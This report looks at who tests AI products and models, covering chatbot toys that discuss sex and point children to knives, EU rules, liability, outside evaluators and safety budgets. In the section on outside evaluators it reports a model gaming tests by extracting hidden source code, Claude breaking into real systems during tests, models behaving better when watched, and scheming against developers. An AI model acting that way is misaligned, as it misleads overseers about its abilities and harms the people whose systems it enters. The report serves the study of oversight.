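The case for regulating downstream developers is that rules for the original developer may otherwise achieve little. For example, a law could require the original developer to train its model to refuse questions about chemical weapons, but a downstream developer could then remove the refusals. The downstream developer is also the only one that knows exactly what it changed and for what purpose.

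One argument against imposing testing and reporting duties on downstream developers is that there are so many of them. Williams and colleagues point out that Hugging Face, a website where people share models, reportedly hosts over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Their developers range from students to multinationals. The duties would burden a two-person start-up much more than Microsoft, and malicious developers would probably ignore them. Williams and colleagues also call verifiable cases of concrete harm by downstream developers "surprisingly scarce", though they suggest this may be because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular modification.

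They compare three options:

- **Regulate downstream developers directly.** The law could require some of them to test for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. Regulators would have to find criteria that pick out the risky few.
- **Make the original developer responsible.** It could have to add safeguards that survive fine-tuning, or limit which changes customers can make. A regulator then deals with a handful of rich companies, but it may have no power to step in when their safeguards fail, and nervous developers may forbid useful changes.
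- **Add no new rules.** Governments could clarify how the existing law on compensation applies and publish voluntary guidance. This costs the least, and may not be enough.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance now. They also recommend that any regulation of original developers include some duties to limit the risks of modification. They would add targeted rules for downstream developers only where those companies can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. That order seems sensible for weapons and cyberattacks, where the danger comes mainly from the most capable models, which few companies make. It helps less with products for children or patients, which can do harm even when built on ordinary models. Williams and colleagues also leave out companies that use a model without modifying it.

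### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets out what information developers owe their customers and when a customer becomes a developer. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build these models into AI systems enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, the input formats and sizes it accepts, and information about its training data. Developers that release models under free and open-source licences are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

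The annex doesn't list safety test results. Developers of the most capable models must document these results for regulators, but a toy maker can't demand them under the same article. To get them, it would have to argue that it needs them to understand the model's limitations.

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties. The usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The new duties, such as documenting the data used, generally cover only the modification.

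Very few companies will reach that threshold. If computing power is roughly proportional to cost, a fine-tuning run at 1% of the original's cost would have to be over 30 times larger to reach it. Connecting a model to tools never counts because it involves no training, even though Davidson and colleagues found that such additions can improve a model as much as a large increase in training. The rule is easy to apply and spares small firms, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk.

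### PIRG's first tests of AI toys

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, publishes an annual report on dangerous toys. For the 2025 edition, the 40th, Murray and colleagues bought four toys with AI chatbots inside. One couldn't hold an internet connection long enough to be tested. The others were Miko 3, a small robot; Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio; and Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could switch to other models.

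The researchers first asked each toy about sex, drugs and violence early in a conversation. All three mostly changed the subject or told the child to ask an adult, although Kumma tended to give some information first. Kumma also told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches around the house.

The researchers then kept talking for ten minutes to an hour. Curio's rocket kept to its limits. Miko 3 remembered almost nothing from one question to the next, so it was dull to talk to, but conversations had little chance to drift. Kumma, which ran on GPT-4o, took up a sexual topic that a researcher had mentioned, discussed it in increasing detail, and introduced new topics, including role-play between teachers and students.

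The toy Kumma gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match when running on a model from the French company Mistral. A toy maker that lets people choose the model has to test each one, because good results with GPT-4o are weak evidence of how the toy will behave with another model.

These tests can't show how often children hear such things, because Murray and colleagues chose the topics and pressed some of them persistently. They concede that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions. Even without a failure rate, it is clear that a teddy bear shouldn't say such things at all.

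### OpenAI's response

Before publication, OpenAI referred PIRG to its usage policies and said it gives companies tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. Murray and colleagues couldn't establish whether toy makers use those tools or are required to. They also asked why OpenAI let other companies put its models in toys for young children when it didn't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT.

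After the report came out, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). The suspension didn't change how OpenAI accepted new customers.

PIRG tested that next, in a March 2026 report covered by Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. PIRG's researchers signed up as developers with five AI companies. Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The researchers then built a chatbot that imitated a teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

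Google's terms forbid customers from using its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys online whose makers claimed to use those models. OpenAI told PIRG that its ban on FoloToy remained in force, but FoloToy was still advertising access to GPT-5.1. FoloToy may have been lying, or it may have opened another account, and OpenAI didn't clarify.

In response to the report, OpenAI said that its rules apply to every developer using its API, that it acts against those who break them, and that it runs classifiers to protect minors. This describes a system that catches violations after they happen. If OpenAI asked customers at sign-up whether their products are for children, it could identify the toy makers who answer honestly and check their products first, though this wouldn't stop those who lie.

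### The 2026 tests and Amazon's rule

PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report. Two of them, a panda from GoLabs and a bunny from Alilo, talked explicitly about sex and described where to look for dangerous objects at home, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Their filters weakened as the conversations went on. PIRG had documented the same weakness in Kumma a year earlier, and OpenAI had described it in its own products before that.

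Retailers acted faster than they had the year before. NBC News tested a plush cat, sold for children as young as three, and found that it described massacres and gang rape. On November 17, *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Walmart, Target and Macy's had agreed to pull the toy after NBC News contacted them, but that Amazon was still selling it. Within days, Amazon had also begun to remove toys flagged in the PIRG report, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026).

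On November 23, over 150 organisations and experts signed a letter asking Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys. By early December, Amazon had taken down toys from at least eight brands, but eBay had not followed. Amazon told PIRG that brands selling AI toys "must be pre-approved and meet additional safety and privacy requirements" (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). Fairplay, one of the groups behind the letter, found a few toys still on sale on Amazon and objected that nobody outside the company knew how approval would work.

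The rule gives toy makers a strong reason to test, because many of them depend on selling through Amazon. But the first removals were rather indiscriminate and included Miko, even though PIRG's researchers had noted improvements in Miko 3. The rule also doesn't cover sales on a toy maker's own website, which is where PIRG found Kumma in 2025. And a toy can change after Amazon approves it, because the maker can remotely switch it to another AI model. Amazon would have to require a new test after each switch, and would need a way to learn of the switch.

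Two states have gone further. Giella reports that California will suspend sales of certain chatbot toys for children under 16 for four years, starting in January 2027. New York's five-year suspension starts in February 2027 and covers toys for children 12 and under.

Several companies could have caught Kumma's behaviour before PIRG did:

| Step | Who could have caught it | What a check would have involved |
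|---|---|---|
| Testing GPT-4o before release | OpenAI | Hour-long conversations in which a tester plays a child and drifts towards an adult topic |
| Opening FoloToy's account | OpenAI | Asking whether the product is for children and, if so, requesting test results |
| Building the bear | FoloToy | The same long conversations with the finished toy, on every model that owners can select |
| Putting it on sale | Any retailer that stocks it | Asking for the results, then buying a toy and trying it |
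| Everyday use | OpenAI and FoloToy | An alert when sexual content appears in an account that serves a toy |
| Playtime | Parents | Listening in, though few would sit through an hour |

FoloToy was best placed to find the problem, since it had the finished bear and needed only patience. OpenAI had the best chance of preventing the same failure in other toys, because one question at sign-up would have reached all its customers.

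### When each company assumes another has tested

OpenAI could point to a policy that made its customers responsible. A toy maker could assume that a famous company's model was already safe, and a shop could assume that the toy maker had checked. Each assumption is fairly natural, but together they can mean that nobody has tested the product in the form a child will use.

Before ChatGPT was released, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). They discussed questions from responsible AI guidelines, such as how a system might hurt people. The engineers often thought these questions were outside their power, skills or job. Some thought people earlier or later in the supply chain should deal with them.

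Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that people can use without knowing how they work. Modularity saves a lot of effort, but engineers also learn from it to consider their job finished when their part works as described, and to see what others do with it as someone else's concern. The interviews show how engineers explain the gap but not how common it is, and 27 people can't represent an industry that has since grown a great deal.

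It would be useful to know how many customers turn on the safety tools that developers offer. PIRG couldn't find this out for toys. OpenAI could make a rough count, because it runs both the models and the moderation service and could check which accounts use both. The count would miss customers who use another company's filter. Miko, for instance, seems to rely partly on Google's Gemini for its guardrails. But it would be worth contacting any company that makes children's products and uses no filter at all.

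Developers and customers can avoid most of this confusion by naming the tests in the contract. A developer could require any company with a product for children to run 60 conversations of an hour each on the finished product and submit the transcripts. If the product fails in one long conversation out of 20, the 60 conversations have about a 95% chance of including at least one failure. A toy maker could run them in under two weeks with one tester, or faster with a second model playing the child. The developer would then have to read the results, which takes more staff time than using a sign-up form.

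### Strict liability

Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) compares this to the rule in many places that tiger owners are responsible for anyone their tiger hurts, whatever precautions they took.

Under the more common rule of negligence, an injured family has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. That is difficult when the developer holds the evidence and can blame the toy maker. In an invented example, a developer could prevent $5 million of harm a year by spending $2 million on checking customers who make children's products. If it expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm because most families can't prove their case, skipping the checks costs it $1 million and saves $2 million. If it had to pay the full $5 million, the checks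 would be worth the money.

Strict liability would therefore give developers a reason to find out what their customers are building, without a regulator having to specify each test. It would also help families when the toy maker is small, bankrupt or on another continent.

But liability only works for harms that a court can trace and price. A burn from a match leads to a medical bill. It is much harder to put a figure on what a frightening conversation does to a five-year-old, and nearly impossible to prove that a talking bear made a child worse at keeping friends. A catastrophe could also cost more than any developer owns, so the developer couldn't pay for all the damage.

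Kahn also warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI, since a developer that releases its weights might have to pay for harm other people cause with them. It could also push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for a toy's failures anyway may prefer to make the toy itself, keep the profit and control the design.

Developers could also refuse customers who work with children or patients, but this would exclude careful companies with useful products. Or they could make customers promise to repay any damages, which would move the cost back to the toy maker. A small company's promise is worth little without insurance, and an insurer would have its own reasons to ask whether anyone had tested the toy.

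## What outside evaluators and researchers add

PIRG's researchers could test AI toys without anyone's permission, but they couldn't see OpenAI's logs. Outside evaluators differ in what they can see, who chooses their questions and what they are free to publish, and these differences strongly influence which harms they find.

| | Access | Who chooses the questions | What they may publish | Harms they tend to find |
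|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors the developer invites | Unreleased models, versions without safeguards, some internal records | The developer and the assessor, by agreement | What remains after the developer's review | Weapons, cyberattacks, models that work against their developer |
| Government institutes | Some models before release | The institute, within its government's priorities | Their own results, minus anything too sensitive | Security threats, some social and psychological effects |
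| Academics, consumer groups and journalists | Products anyone can buy, and public documents | They do | Whatever the law allows | Bad advice, bias, sexual content, flattery |
| People who report flaws or incidents | Their own experience, or what they see at work | Nobody, since they report what they come across | Anything, unless a contract or bounty rule forbids it | Ways round safeguards, privacy leaks, injuries |

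### Testing by invitation

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company listed the testers of its o3 model as the American and British government institutes and three independent organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI wanted them "to add an additional layer of validation for key risks". Validation is useful, but it covers only risks that someone has already thought to test for.

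The outside tests of GPT-5 followed the same pattern. OpenAI arranged for assessors to study long autonomous tasks, scheming (a model secretly working against its developer), the planning of laboratory experiments, and cyberattacks. The assessors used their own methods, but all four subjects closely match categories in the Preparedness Framework, two of them Tracked Categories and two Research Categories.

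Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The European Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that is.

An evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows that such testing can still uncover important problems. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR wanted to measure the length of the software tasks the model could complete. The result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, because the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden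 source code that gave the expected answer. OpenAI had invited METR to study a familiar subject, and METR found a problem that affects how far anyone can trust the scores.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. A model can do damage inside the company long before it is released, for example by interfering with its successor's training. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. And a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo points out that final testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development.

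### OpenAI's embedded assessments

After that break-in, Sam Altman promised on September 12, 2026, that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company.

| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI agreed to provide |
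|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data and records, flagged behaviour, and researchers who can explain them |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training, to find faults and improve alignment | A place for its researchers, who study models' inner workings with Goodfire's own platform |
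| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected tests, and many transcripts |

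METR and Apollo have some freedom within their scopes. METR sets its own priorities within the one training run. Apollo is sending six people for four months to test four claims, including that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the help and considers all four organisations good choices.

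Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. The six-week pilot starts in early December. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access at any point, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

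Transluce first raises any disagreement over access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI. It can then take the disagreement to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the complete report. No one outside the OpenAI organisation can settle a dispute, although the committee is meant to be independent of the managers whose decisions it reviews.

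Transluce controls what its public report concludes, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may tell readers if this meaningfully affected its conclusions. A stricter rule bars Transluce from publishing anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. Apollo argues for embedding largely because of what models do before release, so this rule keeps some of the most relevant results from the public.

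Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must also bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list.

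Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

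Von Arx's objection matters most for harms that nobody thought to include in the scope. An assessor who asks for records about scheming will get only those records, but the only sign of another problem might be an engineer's complaint in a chat channel.

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo has gone further in describing its limits. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on December 4 that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had described the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo might therefore be unable to answer its own questions firmly. It still plans to publish reports, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the agreement. If Apollo explained in a report why it couldn't answer a question, that would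 at least stop OpenAI from presenting the pilot as proof of safety.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic asked METR to review an argument rather than a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues in eight numbered claims that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they act on aims their developer didn't intend. Anthropic claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned without the company having noticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent the worst results of some kinds of misalignment.

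METR assessed Anthropic's report in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk had been low as of July. METR based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

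The reason matters more than the verdict, because it may stop being true when Anthropic builds a more capable model. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They had read the internal version, and examples missing from the public one led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

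METR ran no tests for this review. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight and based it entirely on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but did neither. METR made some small changes after Anthropic's feedback, but none altered a conclusion.

METR had much better access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, but readers saw less of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping rival developers. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, say that the redactions mattered, and list important evidence it could not discuss.

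METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows why the access was still worth having. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. That threshold is supposed to prompt action before the danger is large, so a disagreement about whether it has been crossed matters in practice even when both sides agree about the present risk.

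### Checking a developer's claims

Apollo Research proposed a standard for this kind of work in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), before OpenAI's pilot began. Under the standard, a developer makes claims about safety, evaluators inside the company try to verify or disprove them, and the public gets the results. The design borrows from auditing in other high-stakes industries. Apollo warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

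OpenAI's pilot with Apollo gives Apollo claims to review, but Apollo considers its access too narrow. In its October review of Anthropic, METR also had claims to review, but it had access only to a document. Neither arrangement is known to require the developer to delay or change anything after a bad finding.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, doubts that the field is ready for auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies don't generally make standard claims that an outsider could verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on them. She wants the evidence itself to be public so that people can work out standards together.

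Anthropic's eight claims partly address her first point but not her second, because a claim that harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated" is a judgement that no single test result could refute. The heavy redactions in November support her worry about relying on opaque judgement, though Anthropic may be right that some of the removed evidence would have sped up its competitors.

### Government institutes

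A government institute can decide for itself which harms to study. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, studied more than 30 of the most advanced systems over two years. Its priorities overlap heavily with those of developers. It concentrates on chemical, biological and cyber misuse because those harms could be especially large.

AISI also studies effects on individuals and society, including how far models can manipulate people's beliefs. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, but AISI could keep studying it without OpenAI's permission. AISI has also tested GPT-5.5's ability to attack computer systems and whether models would sabotage safety research. In April 2026, it published a paper on how the wording of a user's message affects how sycophantic the model's answer is. That study needed no confidential information, since anyone can reword a question and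 compare the answers. AISI depends much more on the developer's cooperation to study unreleased models.

### Working without the developer's data

Academics and journalists can choose any subject but often have to infer what a company knows. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores what developers disclose for its transparency index. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI a zero for explaining how it acquires training data, although the company had named broad sources such as the public internet, partners and users. A low score is evidence of poor disclosure, but it can't show what was in the data.

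The lack of usage data is a bigger obstacle for research on everyday harm. Suppose a psychologist wants to study 100 people with signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and asks ordinary users to donate their conversations. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show such signs in a given week, so she would need about 67,000 donors, while OpenAI could start with roughly 1.2 million such users. Recruiting from support groups would be much cheaper, but then she couldn't say how common the problem was or how her volunteers differed from other users.

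Developers have sometimes worked with outsiders to study everyday harm, as in OpenAI's well-being study with MIT and Anthropic's trial of its privacy tool. But in both cases the company decided who could take part, and researchers who lose that permission can't repeat the study on later models.

OpenAI has also begun to bring in people who study education. According to Stanford SCALE's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education*, the company calls the existing evidence on AI and learning "early and mixed" and recognises that students may use AI to get answers without doing the thinking. The Learning Lab is supposed to maintain a research network across future model releases and give its members access to OpenAI's technical teams. But researchers will also need to link students' use of AI to their test results to find out whether students learn less.

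Outside researchers wouldn't always need access to individual conversations. A developer could publish weekly counts for a fixed set of harms, along with the definitions and the classifiers' error rates, and let a few approved researchers check a sample in a secure room. This would show whether a problem grew after an update, but it would be less useful for explaining why. Researchers would still depend on the developer's definitions, but they could challenge them in public.

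### Reporting flaws without being punished

Most people who run into a harmful answer aren't researchers, and they may have nowhere useful to send it. Some ChatGPT users emailed Altman himself in March 2025. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues compare this with software security, where people have long-established ways to report a fault and give the company time to fix it. They make three proposals for general-purpose AI:

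- A standard report form and rules of conduct would help the developer reproduce a flaw and judge how urgent it is.
- Developers would run reporting programmes that cover a wide range of flaws and protect people who test in good faith.
- A shared system would pass each report to every company it may affect, since a trick that defeats one model often works on others.

The legal protection matters because testing a safeguard usually means trying to break it. A researcher who asks a chatbot hundreds of questions about self-harm looks much like a user violating the rules, so the developer may close the account or, in principle, sue. A *safe harbour* is a developer's promise not to close the accounts of, or sue, researchers who follow agreed rules.

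Developers have only partly adopted rewards and protections for outside researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered rewards for finding ways around their safeguards against biological weapons, a risk both companies already rank near the top. Outsiders have no comparable incentive to check whether a model gives worse medical advice in Swahili. Signatories to the European Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain conditions, but that promise concerns systemic risk.

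American law has changed less. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for researchers who test generative AI for bias and similar problems. It reasoned that the obstacles came largely from the companies' control of their own platforms, which a copyright exemption wouldn't change. If that is right, the companies could remove many of the obstacles themselves by changing their terms.

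### What 76 experts expected to work

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports how 76 experts judged 27 safety measures against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and harmful bias. The ranges below show the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks.

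| Measure | Experts who agreed it would effectively reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Outside assessment of the company's testing procedure | 63–83% |
| Audits of the model by third parties before release | 62–87% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |

At least 97% of the experts thought each of these was technically feasible. Incident reports scored well even for bias, a harm that company frameworks mostly leave out. One likely reason is that the same reporting system can handle reports of incidents as different as a power cut, a job applicant's rejection and the theft of a model.

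The survey measured opinion about what would work, and Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure and that competent regulators oversaw it. High ratings for audits are therefore weak evidence of how well a voluntary pilot would work when the developer controls its scope. The sample also included few people from industry, which would have to carry out the measures. About 40% of the experts worked in universities, another 40% in non-profits, and only 7.9%, or six people, in industry.

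The 27 measures included two versions of better access for outside researchers. One offered a research API with legal and technical safe harbours, and the other offered access to things such as training data, model internals and stable versions to study. Neither was among the eight priorities, and neither description mentioned records of how people use the model. Even people who want more outside scrutiny seem to think mainly of access to the model, which helps researchers study risks from weapons and scheming much more than loneliness.

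### Whether outsiders fill the gaps

Invited assessors mostly work on risks that the developer already ranks high. This was true of the GPT-5 tests, and OpenAI's four embedded assessments all concern alignment and safeguards. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had published four priority areas and seven principles for such work, so the company helps set the agenda for the whole field as well as for each contract.

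One partial exception is Transluce, which will examine whether OpenAI's tests detect manipulation, a risk close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI dropped. But its pilot concerns the quality of alignment tests, and a model can pass a test for deliberate manipulation and still encourage a lonely user to keep talking until four in the morning.

Outside evaluators can reveal a great deal even when they study the same subject as the developer. METR was working on Anthropic's own list when it concluded that the monitoring looked weaker than the public had reason to believe. Preparing material for an outside evaluator can also help a developer find what it missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. While assembling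 transcripts to share with METR, the company discovered a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Outsiders without privileged access have done more than those with it to add new subjects, such as what toys tell children. But they usually can't tell how often a problem occurs, which a developer needs to know to decide how much staff time it deserves. Both kinds of outsider therefore tend to miss harms that are common, slow and visible mainly in usage data.

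### Judging an outside assessment

Someone reading an outside assessment can ask:

- **Was the harm already on the developer's list?** If it was, the assessment can deepen the evidence but doesn't widen coverage.
- **Could the assessor change the question?** METR can choose its priorities within one of OpenAI's training runs, but it would need a new agreement to study teenagers who use ChatGPT at night.
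- **Did the assessor collect new evidence?** PIRG did. METR's October review of Anthropic examined the company's own evidence, and was useful because METR drew a different lesson from it.
- **Who was in the test?** An assessment of a bare model can miss what happens when a child, a patient or a customer's software is involved.
- **What could the developer remove, and would readers know?** "No redactions" means more when the assessor had access to something worth redacting.
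- **Would a bad result have changed anything?** A named decision, such as a delayed release or a new test at every release, is better evidence than a promise to consider the findings.

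## Assigning staff, computing power and money to safety research

A developer can rank a risk quickly, but acting on the ranking takes researchers and computing power. Both are scarce, and the developer could instead use them to train its next model or serve more customers.

### From a ranked risk to a team

Developers usually start by making somebody responsible for the work. In October 2023, while preparing the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set up a team, also called Preparedness, to run the framework and do the research behind it. An older team, Safety Systems, kept working to make models safe before and after release. Anthropic divides the work differently. Its *Frontier Red Team* describes a team that studies what models can do in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. Its *Alignment* describes a separate team that trains Claude to be helpful,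 honest and harmless and tests whether it is.

The team then needs a goal. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example for chemical and biological weapons, which rank high on the company's list of risks. Anthropic was already paying outsiders to find ways round the classifiers that block help with such weapons, and hundreds of people had taken part. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method by January 1, 2027 that would find at least as much as all of them combined, and it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding. Its researchers built an automated system, compared it with the rewards programmes that ran from April to September, and finished in October. The published goal includes a deadline and a way to judge success, but no headcount or budget.

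A safety team also needs computing power, because many experiments involve running or retraining a model thousands of times. Three researchers with enough chips may get more done than ten without. At OpenAI, executives who must also consider launch dates and sales have the final say on safeguards.

### Research, routine testing and product safeguards

"Safety work" covers three activities. *Research* tries to discover something not yet known, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding its reasoning. *Routine testing* applies known tests to each new model. *Product safeguards* are the filters, monitors and human reviewers that operate whenever people use the model. Safeguards cost more as the number of users grows, and testing costs more as the number of releases grows. A research project costs about the same however many people use the product.

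These jobs compete for the same people, since whoever invented a test is often the best person to explain an odd result. When OpenAI's monitoring system raises its most urgent kind of alert about a model in training, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Being on call makes it harder for a researcher to finish a year-long project.

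Routine testing can take up a lot of staff time. For example, if testing one model occupies ten people for four weeks, a company that releases a model every month needs those ten people for 48 weeks a year, which is nearly all their working time. If it releases two a month, it needs ten more people or shorter tests.

Automated safety tests free researchers for other work, but they mostly repeat questions that somebody has already thought of. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports in April 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, whom the article calls the company's chief of preparedness, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". That same month, the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users passed OpenAI's automated tests.

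### Why the figures are rarely public

Companies seldom publish how they divide staff, money or computing power. One reason is that rivals could learn from the figures what a company is working on and how many chips it has. Safety research is also hard to define. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique and then turned out to make chatbots much more helpful. A company could honestly report a large safety budget or a small one, depending on whether it included that work.

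Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that outsiders can't see what goes on inside AI companies. It proposes that these companies publish three measures, including how they allocate computing power, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic also plans to let outside organisations monitor such numbers from inside the company. That would make the numbers easier to trust, but readers could compare two companies only if both distinguished safety research from other research in the same way.

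### What three companies published, 2022 to 2024

Outsiders don't have the companies' safety budgets, so they have counted papers instead. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The count is now out of date, but the paper also analyses why companies choose some subjects over others, and later events have tested that analysis.

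They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server for papers about "safe AI development", meaning technical work to build systems that are unlikely to lead to large-scale accidents or misuse. A paper counted if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked there. They then used the titles and abstracts to put each paper into the best-fitting of 11 categories, with a language model as a check.

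Some of the category names need explaining:

- *Enhancing human feedback* means finding better ways to train models on people's judgements, including when a task is too hard for people to judge unaided.
- *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to translate the numbers inside a model into concepts that people can understand.
- *Robustness* research improves how a model behaves on unusual or hostile input.
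- *Model organisms* are simple models that researchers deliberately give a bad trait, such as deceptiveness, so that they can study it as biologists study disease in mice.
- *Control* means preventing a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned.

Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives for each category. Research can improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. The table summarizes their assessments.

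| Approach | Papers | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness to the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 (39%) | Fewer offensive replies | Fewer replies that break the law | Large, because models become much more helpful |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 (24%) | Weak with customers, good for hiring | Mixed. It helps meet rules on explaining decisions, but may bring them sooner | Indirect, possibly large |
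| Robustness | 10 (13%) | Fewer public embarrassments | Strong in fields such as surgery and driving | Opens up high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | Supports claims of safety, unless the model fails | Strong, as governments increasingly require them | Some lessons for making models more capable |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 (4%) | Small for now | Weak, apart from liability | May limit what a model can do |
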